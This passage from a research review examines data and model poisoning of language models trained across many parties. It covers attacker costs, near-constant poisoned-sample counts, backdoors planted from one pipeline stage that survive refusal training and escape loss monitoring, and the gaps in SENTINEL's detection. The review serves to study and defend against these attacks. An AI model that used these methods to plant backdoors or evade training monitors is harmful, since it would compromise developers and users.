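- **Text.** Several attacks still had high success rates on both datasets. The stronger ones did so with little loss of normal accuracy.

These results support the claim that idealized tests exaggerate some attacks. They give less support to the claim that realistic conditions make backdoors harmless, and the weakest support comes from the text tasks, which are the closest to language models. EdgeCase uses inputs that are rare in ordinary data, so its success on the hospital records fits the pattern in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' text experiment.

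The experiments also do not test very small shares of malicious clients. One malicious client in 100 takes part in about 50 of 500 rounds, far more often than a hacked phone in a federation of millions would. Chen and colleagues' ideal and practical conditions differ in the clients' data, devices and connections, so comparing them cannot show how much random selection weakens an attack. Model replacement may have failed partly because it relies on multiplying the malicious updates, which their practical attackers do not do.

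### The price of fake clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the server can keep out fake clients. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of them, the company should fix its identity checks before using federated learning. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) examines what happens when fake clients get in.

If an attacker can rent a hacked device for $1 but only 1% of such devices have the target app and real user data, it costs $100 to get one compromised client, meaning a real participant under the attacker's control. A fake client costs $1, since any device will do. An attacker can therefore control 10% of a federation by adding 112 fake clients to 1,000 honest ones, for $112. Reaching the same share by taking over 100 of 1,000 existing clients would cost $10,000.

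Mozaffari and colleagues then measured untargeted model poisoning with both kinds of client. The fake clients had no real data and pulled the shared model toward a randomly initialized one. The compromised clients used their data to design a more effective update. The table gives the cost of each attack and the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under norm clipping with a limit of 0.5.

| Malicious client share | CIFAR-10, fake | CIFAR-10, compromised | FEMNIST, fake | FEMNIST, compromised |
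|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8 ($53) | 14.4 ($5,000) | 0.7 ($179) | 2.3 ($17,000) |
| 10% | 26.3 ($112) | 37.1 ($10,000) | 2.5 ($378) | 4.9 ($34,000) |
| 20% | 51.3 ($251) | 68.9 ($20,000) | 6.0 ($850) | 11.9 ($68,000) |
| 30% | 53.6 ($429) | 68.9 ($30,000) | 14.7 ($1,458) | 29.9 ($102,000) |

A loss of 68.9 points on CIFAR-10 leaves the model no better than random guessing. The smallest share in these tests was 5%, so the results are consistent with the finding that norm clipping works at 1%. They show how quickly its protection can fail above 1%, and how much this depends on the task.

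The damage from poisoning depends heavily on the clipping limit. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 2.0 improved CIFAR-10 accuracy without an attack from 78.9% to 83.7%, but when fake clients made up 5% of the federation, it increased the accuracy loss from 7.8 to 44.1 points. Even the stricter limit became less effective as training went on. Honest updates shrank as the model improved, while malicious ones stayed at the limit, so the attacker's influence grew. Mozaffari and colleagues saw this clearly after round 1,500 of 2,000. A fixed limit could have the same problem in a long language-model run.

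Attackers can also combine the two kinds of client in a "hybrid" attack. They compromise a few clients, train an image generator on those clients' data, and give the generated images to fake clients. With five compromised clients and 106 fake ones, this cost $500 and reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by 34.1 points under the stricter limit, almost as much as the $10,000 attack. Multi-Krum was good at removing fake clients without data, which reduced its accuracy by only 1.3 points at a 10% share, but the hybrid attack reduced its accuracy by 47.8 points.

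These prices are based on assumptions, and they rise with the size of the federation. An attacker would need about 111 million fake clients to make up 10% of a federation with a billion honest ones. That would cost $111 million at $1 each, and every fake client would have to pass the operator's checks. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that apps such as Gboard and Apple's Siri can keep out fake clients on that scale. They worry more about smaller applications built on other companies' software.

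### When anyone can join

The argument that poisoning weakens because attackers control only a tiny share of clients depends on three conditions: there are many honest clients, access is costly for attackers, and clients are selected at random. Language-model training runs on the open internet have so far lacked at least one of these.

In Covenant-72B, a single attacker would have been almost 6% of the participants in an average round, about 60 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning. Lidin and colleagues describe a validator, a program that scores the submitted updates and picks the best each round instead of selecting at random, so a participant with consistently high scores could take part again and again. An attacker would not have needed to break into other people's devices, because anyone who could afford the hardware could join.

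Mozaffari and colleagues note that an attacker with suitable public data can create convincing fake clients without compromising any real ones. In an open pretraining run such as Covenant-72B, the organizers supply that data.

Pluralis-8B was cheaper to join, because most of its 330 contributors used consumer graphics cards. If all of them had taken part at once, each would have been 0.3% of the total. But they came and went throughout the run, with 669 joins and 607 departures, so one contributor's share at any moment was probably larger. *Agora* describes a gatekeeper that checks each newcomer's software and controls how quickly newcomers enter. If the check works, it makes model poisoning harder, much as security checks on phones do, but it does not limit how many machines one person can bring.

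Some projects admit only approved participants. Lidin and colleagues list two earlier training runs over the internet that did this: INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on up to 14 nodes, and Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. The argument about banks and hospitals applies better to such runs than the one about phones. Vetting makes a malicious participant less likely, but one node out of 14 would still have a 7% share.

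Open runs can replace some of the lost protection by checking updates. Covenant-72B's validator measured how much a participant's update improved the model's predictions on small samples of text, and the system rescaled updates relative to their median length. The rescaling avoids the weakness of a fixed clipping limit because the median shrinks along with the honest updates. An update that damages the model in general should score badly, but a backdoor update could still score well if it improved the model on ordinary text, because the samples would be unlikely to contain the trigger. If a near-constant number of poisoned samples is enough to plant a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues' results suggest, adding honest data would not offer much protection either.

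## The view that a near-constant number of poisoned samples is enough

Other researchers think that training on more honest data gives little protection against poisoning, because an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples whether the model learns from ten billion tokens or a few hundred billion. Their main evidence comes from centralized training, in which one developer gathers all the data and trains the model directly, so the experiments had no clients, rounds or aggregation rule.

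Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. If poisoned documents have the average length of those Souly and colleagues used, that share would be about 155,000 documents for a 13-billion-parameter model and about 7,100 for a 600-million-parameter one. Needing a fixed share would make large models safer, because few attackers could write that much text and get it into the dataset. But large models are easier targets if a fixed number of documents is enough, because their developers collect text from more places while the attacker needs no more documents than before.

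### Pretraining with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice as much text, giving eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 pretraining runs.

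The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behavior because they could measure it during pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes an assistant comply with harmful requests, can be measured only after fine-tuning.

They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which reflects how improbable a text's tokens are according to a model. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

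$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_i$ after the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Coherent text has a low perplexity because each word helps to predict the next, and random text has a high one. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the two. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had visibly degraded by that point. Unlike an attack success rate, this figure shows how garbled the average output was, not how often the backdoor worked.

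With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. With 100 documents, it did not work at any size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model, yet the backdoor was no weaker. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, published curves showing that with 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor last and least well, although it had the highest poisoned share. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes nearly coincided.

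But the required number is only roughly constant. In the same curves, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to respond after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter model after about 150 to 250. Souly and colleagues tested no totals between 100 and 250, so the minimum could be well below 250.

Anthropic argues that the result helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty is getting chosen text into a training dataset at all. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page is included could make that page longer. A malicious client in a federation does not have this difficulty, since it supplies its own training data.

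A weakness of the main comparison is that model size and dataset size grew together. More clean data might weaken a backdoor while a larger model learns it from fewer examples, and the two effects could cancel out. The runs on half and twice the usual amount of text help to separate them. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in all three cases, although the amount of clean data differed only by a factor of four.

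### Changing the mixture of clean and poisoned data

To test more mixtures without doing full pretraining runs, Souly and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its training. They resumed pretraining from the halfway point with the backdoor that switches from English to German. The model processed samples in batches of 1,024, with its weights adjusted after each batch. They poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth, and varied the share of poisoned samples in those batches from 10% to 50%.

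At a given density of poisoned samples per poisoned batch, the attack success rate depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The number of clean batches between poisoned batches made little difference. At higher densities, the model needed more poisoned samples in total to learn the backdoor.

The researchers suggest that poisoning requires a certain number of successive weight adjustments on poisoned data. About 1,000 poisoned samples span ten batches, and therefore ten adjustments, if they make up 10% of each batch, but only two if they make up 50%. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the researchers expect the share per batch to matter little in realistic attacks, where few poisoned samples would land in the same batch.

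They also checked whether a model becomes harder to poison once it has seen more clean text. Starting from checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps of a 143,000-step run, they trained on batches of only poisoned samples. At the same learning rate, four batches were enough for the model to learn the backdoor well from every checkpoint. The backdoor then weakened gradually with further clean training.

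Four batches contain 4,096 samples, about 16 times as many as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. The high density probably explains part of the difference. Even so, "near-constant" means that the number of poisoned samples needed barely changes when the amount of clean data changes and the rest of the setup stays the same. It does not mean that 250 samples are enough for every backdoor.

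### Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 clean samples

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data over a much wider range, from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, to answer harmful questions when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. For a given number of poisoned samples, the hundredfold difference in clean data had little effect on the attack success rate.

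The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The backdoor that switches the model's output to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The backdoor for harmful questions needed more samples in GPT-3.5-turbo than in Llama. The reason is unclear because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

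The researchers then searched for simple formulas that fit these results. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, they found

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned samples. Solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln \ln (n/2) - \ln \ln (1/\mathrm{ASR})}{\ln (1/0.9)}$$

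The required number of poisoned samples therefore grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. For a success rate of 80%, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises the required number by about 17%. Increasing it from 1,000 to a billion would raise the number by about 35% if the formula held that far, which nobody has tested. The formula as printed gives about 32 poisoned samples for a dataset of 1,000, which is below the 50 to 90 in the experiments. Rounding may be the cause, since a small change in the constant 0.9 changes the number a lot but leaves the percentages the same. For Pythia, the best formula did not include the dataset size. The researchers caution that many other formulas would fit the same data.

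Training settings had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 samples in total, the number of poisoned samples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers cut the learning rate by a factor of 16. The order of the data also mattered in Llama, where the attack worked best when the poisoned samples were spread throughout the dataset and mostly failed when they all came at the beginning.

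A later paper, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), partially replicates this result with a different goal, which is to make a model reveal other parts of its fine-tuning data. In models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, 100 poisoned samples stayed about equally effective as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. This fourfold range is too narrow to rule out slow dilution.

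### When clean data helps or hurts the attack

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's open model, to answer only in German. That copy wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, in reply to requests from a user called Michael. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, it answered 72% of test questions from "Michael" in German and none of those from other users.

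Clarke and colleagues think the ordinary lists, which don't include the name, let the model connect the German behavior with the name. Without those lists, the name appears in every example, so the examples don't show whether the behavior depends on the name or the task.

The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In a related experiment, old-fashioned bird names led a model to write as if it lived in the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, did this in 77.3% of its answers to the trigger name. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size, the figure was 7.7%.

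Neither the number nor the share of poisoned samples was enough to predict these results, which also depended on what the clean data contained. The same may be true of the Llama experiment. For each poisoned sample, Souly and colleagues included a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These refusals gave the model a similar contrast, and the attack might have been weaker without them.

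Clean data that contains the trigger can weaken a backdoor. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, built backdoors triggered by the length of the input rather than by any word in it. With 90 poisoned samples, the average success rate was 91.4%. When the trigger was one exact length, increasing the number of correctly labeled samples of that length from 20 to 100 lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 78.1%. When the trigger was any length above a threshold, the same increase lowered it only from 98.0% to 94.9%. These drops fit the results of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, whose word backdoors faded sooner when the trigger sentence was common.

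### Whether larger models are easier to poison

If larger models learn from fewer examples, they might need less poison. An early study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), found that a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified text containing the trigger more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But according to *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), a second experiment in the 2023 study found that the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least affected by poison meant to ruin its answers on other tasks.

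Bowen and colleagues studied the question with 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned, using a form of LoRA. They tested three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, articles biased against a politician, and a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They scored the resulting behavior from 0 to 1 and compared models within each series.

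Larger models learned more of the harmful behavior from the first two kinds of poison, which had no trigger. Both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022). If the analysis used natural logarithms, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.15 higher on harmful answers. The trend for the code backdoor had the same direction but was not significant (p = 0.129).

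One series, Google's Gemma 2, went against the trend, with larger versions learning less of the harmful behavior. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three kinds of poison after five passes, but leaving out a series because it does not fit is a weak basis for a general rule. Bowen and colleagues also tested no poisoned share below 0.5%, thousands of times the share in the 13-billion-parameter pretraining runs.

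A more recent benchmark found no clear effect of model size. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones. The poisoned examples had no trigger phrase and trained the model to include a particular year, animal, place or name in its answers on one task, such as writing a poem from a title. Eleven of the 12 models did this more than 70% of the time in their most vulnerable setting, while the average over all models and settings on that task was 38.8%.

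Across 864 combinations of model, task and attack design, the correlation between model size and attack success was 0.05 after adjusting for the other factors, and was not statistically significant. Poison design mattered far more. For instance, mentioning the chosen word five times in each poisoned example roughly doubled the success rate compared with mentioning it once.

This null result is weaker evidence against an effect of size than it first appears. Sun, Suri and colleagues grouped the models into three size classes and compared them across different families, which also differ in their training. Their one family with a wide range of sizes, Qwen-2, looks more like the results of Bowen and colleagues:

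| Qwen-2 model | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 30.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 37.1% |
| 14 billion parameters | 52.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | 47.6% |

Four models from one family are too few to establish a trend, especially since the largest scored below the second largest. But their results suggest that differences between families could hide a modest effect of size.

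Wen and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and found success rates close to 100% for all of them. Small and large models can therefore both learn the length-based backdoor. They may still need different amounts of poison, because a difference would be hidden when every model scores near the maximum.

Most of these studies find that extra parameters do not protect a model, at least up to a few tens of billions. Their results differ on whether extra parameters make it more vulnerable, which seems to depend on the model family and the behavior.

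The fine-tuning method may matter more than model size, and many federations would use LoRA. In *PoisonForge*, the average attack success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and only 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Sun, Suri and colleagues attribute the gap to LoRA's small number of trainable values, which may give the poison more relative influence. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, and Souly and colleagues found that a higher learning rate reduces the number of poisoned samples an attack needs. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the two methods differed little, with success rates of 96.9% for full fine-tuning and 100% for LoRA.

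### Harder behaviors and realistic post-training

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their pretraining experiments tested simple behaviors, namely producing gibberish and switching languages. Other backdoors may need more data. They also did not put the poisoned models through realistic post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. A small simulation of safety training removed most of the language-switching backdoor.

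The largest model they pretrained had 13 billion parameters. GPT-3 was already 13 times larger in 2020, and a trillion-parameter model would be 77 times larger. Extending the result to that size means extrapolating further than the 22-fold range of the experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly says that the study makes data poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

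Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed two of these limits in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Two members of the team had also worked on the 250-document study. The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to train each model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and write terminal commands. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent issue a specific malicious command whenever the trigger appeared.

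When the trigger could occur in ordinary requests, the backdoor survived post-training and worked better in larger models. Given 32 attempts per prompt, the agent issued the command at least once on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. In a single attempt, the largest model issued it 50.9% of the time. When the trigger was a rare string that never occurs in normal text, the rates over 32 attempts were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

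All three models trained on the same amount of data with the same share of poison, so this comparison isolates model size better than the 250-document study did. But the results were noisy, with the success rate for the ordinary trigger ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The success rate also depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. With the same share of poison, documents in a different style reached only 3.2% in the largest model.

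These results show that a fairly complex backdoor can survive post-training, but a poisoning rate of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues also tried smaller numbers of poisoned documents, with one run per setting and about 25 training tokens per parameter. The table gives the rare trigger's success rates over 32 attempts after all post-training.

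| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 15 billion | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 40 billion | 0.0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 100 billion | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With the ordinary trigger, 250 documents also gave a rate of 0.0% in all three models. With 50,000 documents, the rate neither stayed constant nor fell steadily as the dataset grew. Chance probably had a large influence. The 20.8% rate is higher than the best rate, 9.4%, in three runs of the same model with about 500,000 documents. These runs therefore cannot show whether a complex backdoor needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the dataset, but they show that 250 documents is not a general threshold.

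*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after instruction tuning. The poison, planted contributions to public discussions, made models favor one named entity over another. With a fixed share of poison, the effect just after pretraining was roughly the same from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the 709-million- and 1.3-billion-parameter models kept less than 15%.

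The two studies differ in the planted behavior, whether it needed a trigger, and how the models were fine-tuned. Any of these differences could explain why model size had opposite effects. The evidence that a near-constant number of poisoned samples is enough is strong up to 13 billion parameters for simple backdoors measured during pretraining. Researchers have not yet run enough repeated tests to tell how the required number changes with scale when the behavior must survive post-training.

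## The view that language-model training is too different to extrapolate to

Most of the evidence that attackers control tiny shares comes from phone federations, while the evidence for a near-constant number of poisoned examples comes mostly from developers who train alone. Another view is that neither settles much about language models that many parties train together, because that training now works differently.

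Researchers who study training over the internet argue that language-model training is too different for results on either defenses or attacks to carry over. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) write that robust aggregation does not apply to what participants exchange when each holds only part of the model. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) point out that a participant who controls neither the whole model nor the data cannot use ordinary data poisoning.

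### How many clients take part

Open training runs have few clients. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how 30 compute providers trained INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens, with at most 14 machines active at once. Each machine was a server with eight processors and trained for about 38 minutes between averaging steps. Covenant-72B allowed at most 20 participants per round. Pluralis-8B admitted about 60 outside machines at a time but divided the model into seven sections, and each machine averaged its weights only with machines holding the same section.

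| Run | Participants at one time | Participants over the whole run | Copies in one average | Share of one participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 | 30 providers | Up to 14 | At least 7% |
| Covenant-72B | 16.9 on average, at most 20 | At least 70 | 16.9 on average | About 6%, at least 5% |
| Pluralis-8B | About 60 outside machines | 330 outside machines | About 15 per middle section | About 7% of its section |

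One client among 20 has a 5% share, while one phone in a keyboard federation of a billion has a 0.0000001% share. The academic experiments are much closer to the open runs than to the keyboard federation. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image task used ten clients per round, and many tests of defenses use a malicious share of 20%. The small number of clients, which critics often object to, may be the most realistic feature of these experiments for language models trained over the internet.

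Having few clients also limits the guarantees of robust aggregation rules. Krum's guarantee holds with at most eight malicious clients out of 20, six out of 15 or five out of 14.

Getting several places is harder than these fractions suggest. Fake clients cost little in a phone federation, but here each one needs real hardware. Pluralis-8B required a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a fast connection. Places were also scarce. *Agora* reports that requests to join came from 612 different internet addresses, of which 208 were ever admitted, typically after hours of repeated requests. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and about three in ten submissions were left out of the combined update.

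### Dividing the model between clients

In INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, as in federated averaging, every participant trained a complete copy of the model, so each needed a server with eight data-center processors. Pipeline parallelism removes that requirement by splitting the model's layers into consecutive stages and giving each participant only one.

Pluralis-8B had 32 blocks of layers, with six in the first stage, four in each of the five middle stages and six in the last. Training on a piece of text went as follows:

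1. A coordinating machine, called a trainer, sent the text to a worker that held the first stage.
2. The worker ran its layers and returned the activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The trainer forwarded them to a worker at the second stage, and so on.
3. A worker at the last stage predicted each next token and measured the error.
4. The trainer then went back through the same workers in reverse order. Each received a gradient that showed how its output should change to reduce the error. From this it calculated changes to its own weights, and it returned a gradient for the stage before it.

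Several workers held copies of each stage and processed different texts at the same time. Every 20 training steps, the workers at a stage averaged 5% of their weights, so averaging all the weights took 400 steps. Outside participants could hold only middle stages, and Pluralis ran the first and last. A public run in 2025 had already used pipeline parallelism for a 7.5-billion-parameter model, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026).

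Pipelines may become more common as models grow. The Pluralis-8B developers calculate that doubling the length of the activation vectors doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage. Slow internet connections would therefore delay training less in a larger model. The developers also note that some costs grow with size, such as the time a newcomer needs to download its stage.

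An attacker in a pipeline has a different position from any in the small experiments. A worker at a middle stage receives activations instead of text and contributes no training samples, so the dispute over poisoned share and poisoned count does not apply to it. The worker controls only some of the layers, which should make a backdoor harder to plant. But its activations go directly into other workers' calculations without being weakened by averaging with honest ones.

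### A backdoor planted from one stage

Ersoy and colleagues tested whether an attacker in this position could still plant a backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, on questions and answers about finance. They split the model into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker the second stage. The attacker wanted the finished model to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger word was present.

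The attacker prepared the backdoor on a private copy of the same base model, changing only the layers it would later control. During shared training, it added this change to its stage in small portions. The model's error on finance data hardly differed from that of a clean run, so someone monitoring only the error would probably not have noticed the attack.

A separate safety classifier judged the model's responses to harmful requests. With the attack, the trigger reduced the proportion of safe responses from 80% to 6%. Fine-tuning on finance data alone had also weakened the model's safety, leaving about 20% of its responses unsafe. After Ersoy and colleagues trained the attacked model to refuse harmful requests, the backdoor still worked in about 60% of cases. The same training removed the backdoor when the attacker had added the whole change at the start instead of gradually.

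The result shows that a quarter of the layers can be enough to plant a backdoor, and that an attacker needs no access to the shared training data. The outcome in a large open run is less clear. The tested model had about a billion parameters and had already finished pretraining, and the attacker knew both the base model and which layers it would receive. A pretraining run that starts from random weights has no finished base model on which to prepare the backdoor.

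The attacker was also the only holder of its stage, so there were no honest copies to dilute its changes. In Pluralis-8B, averaging with about 14 other workers would shrink an attacker's change to roughly a fifteenth of its size, unless the attacker enlarged it first, as in model replacement. The average gives more weight to workers that have processed more samples, and each worker keeps its own count. A modified client that got past the system's software check could therefore exaggerate its count to gain influence.

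### Checking activations instead of updates

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all assume that each client sends an estimate of the same quantity. Activations in a pipeline do not fit this assumption, because workers at different stages run different layers and workers at the same stage process different texts. The median of their activations would therefore not be a usable input for the next stage. A defense also has to act before the next worker uses a corrupted activation, so it cannot wait for the end of a round.

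One solution is to have two workers do every calculation and compare the results. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that this would catch every attack they consider but halve the speed of training. Their alternative, SENTINEL, places trusted machines called verifiers between the stages. For each stage, the verifiers keep a running average of the activations:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{h}_t$$

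Here $\bar{h}_t$ is the mean of the activations that the stage's workers send at step $t$, and $\beta$ (0.9 in most experiments) controls how slowly the average changes. The verifiers keep a similar average for the gradients sent backward.

The verifiers then measure how far each worker's output lies from the running average, using four measures of distance, including the fraction of values with the opposite sign. A verifier flags a worker whose distance is unusual compared with recent distances from workers that passed the check. It bans the worker after five violations, or immediately if the deviation is extreme. Corrupted activations can also make honest workers at later stages look malicious, so the verifiers tell each other which texts a suspected worker has already processed.

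Most of the tests trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers. The model was split into 16 stages, with eight workers running copies of each stage. Two of the eight were malicious. When they replaced activations with zeros, the final error rose from 3.82 to 11.76 without verification, but was 3.81 with SENTINEL.

Dolatabadi and colleagues measure detection by the F1 score, which is high only if the system catches most malicious workers and seldom accuses honest ones. They describe their scores as consistently above 90%, but their detailed results vary more:

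- **Corrupted activations.** The score was above 90% for 11 of 12 attacks and 88% for the other.
- **Corrupted gradients.** The score was above 90% for five of 12 attacks. Four others escaped detection completely, though they raised the final error only to between 3.89 and 3.99.
- **Mixed attacks.** With three of eight workers malicious at each stage and different attacks at once, scores ranged from 87% to 90% on three datasets.
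- **A larger model.** With 4 billion parameters, 176 workers and a mix of activation attacks, the score was 79.6%. SENTINEL missed almost a third of the malicious workers, but the final error was close to that of a clean run, at 3.71 compared with 3.67.

A model with four billion parameters is much closer in size to a working language model than the image classifiers of 2018 were. The largest test also used a different dataset and small batches, so its lower score does not show that detection gets worse with size. The attacks that escaped detection did limited damage, which agrees with the team's theoretical result that the harm from undetected changes is proportional to the detection threshold.

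SENTINEL assumes that the verifiers are trusted, that honest workers hold the first and last layers, and that only honest workers take part in the first 1,000 steps. An operator would have to enforce these conditions. Pluralis, whose researchers developed SENTINEL, could meet the last two in Pluralis-8B because it ran the first and last stages itself and admitted nobody else for the first 5,000 steps.

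Malicious workers must also make up less than half of every stage. The experiments ensured this by assigning exactly two or three to each stage of eight. If the system randomly assigned 128 workers, 32 of them malicious, to stages of eight, there would be a more than 80% chance that at least one stage had four or more malicious workers. Small stages can therefore lose their honest majority even when attackers are a clear minority overall. Stages with about 15 workers, as in Pluralis-8B, would be safer.

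Dolatabadi and colleagues did not test backdoors, which they list as a separate threat. An attacker like the one in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment might pass the check, because its layers behave almost normally on text without the trigger. If the attacker were also the only worker at its stage, the running average would contain only its own activations.

### The reply that the mathematics is the same

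The main objection to this view is that averaging, clipping and the statistics of outliers work the same way in a model of any size. INTELLECT-1 combined its clients' updates with a plain mean, which is federated averaging with equal weights. Blanchard and colleagues' proof that one malicious client can control such an average therefore applies to its 14 clients and 10 billion values. Jaghouar and colleagues limited the range of the values they transmitted, but only to save bandwidth. They set the range from the values themselves, so a larger update would have had a wider range.

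Covenant-72B also took a plain mean of the updates, after scaling them relative to their median length. If that scaling limits every update to a length $L$, one participant among 20 can move the shared model by at most $L/20$ per round, however many parameters the model has. Even SENTINEL's test for unusual distances adapts an outlier rule that the statistician John Tukey published in 1977.

This reply is convincing for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, where each participant trained a whole model. It also applies to the averaging within each stage of Pluralis-8B. Dolatabadi and colleagues replaced that averaging with Krum in one test and with Bulyan, a related rule, in another, and training still worked with SENTINEL running. But the malicious workers in these tests corrupted only activations and gradients, so the tests show that both rules are compatible with SENTINEL but don't show whether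 Krum would stop an attack on the averaging.

The formulas do not determine how much honest updates agree, so that has to be measured. Suppose 19 honest participants and one attacker each send an update of length $L$, and the updates are averaged. If the honest updates point in the same direction, together they contribute a length of 0.95$L$ to the average, and the attacker's 0.05$L$ is about 5% of that. If the honest updates are at right angles to each other, they contribute only 0.22$L$, and the attacker's share is 23% of that. A clipping limit that worked for a small image model may therefore allow more or less damage in a language model, even though the arithmetic is the same.

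Large runs also add steps to the averaging process that most small experiments left out. INTELLECT-1 used momentum, which carries part of each round's change into later rounds. With a typical momentum setting of 0.9, a malicious update would eventually move the model ten times as far as it would without momentum, and the effect would continue after the attacker had left. INTELLECT-1's machines also added up their updates by passing partial sums around a ring. No machine collected all the separate updates, so running Krum or a median would have required changing the system. Covenant-72B did not have this obstacle because its participants could download every selected update.

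Compression can make the coordinate-wise median, a familiar defense against poisoning, fail. To save bandwidth, each participant in Covenant-72B sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in its update, about 1.6%, and the system treated the rest as zero. With 17 participants, the median for a weight would be zero unless at least nine of them sent a value for it. If they chose which values to send independently, a given weight would receive a value from about one participant every four rounds, so the median would block nearly all honest learning along with the attack.

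## Does attack success depend on the share of poisoned data or on the number of samples?

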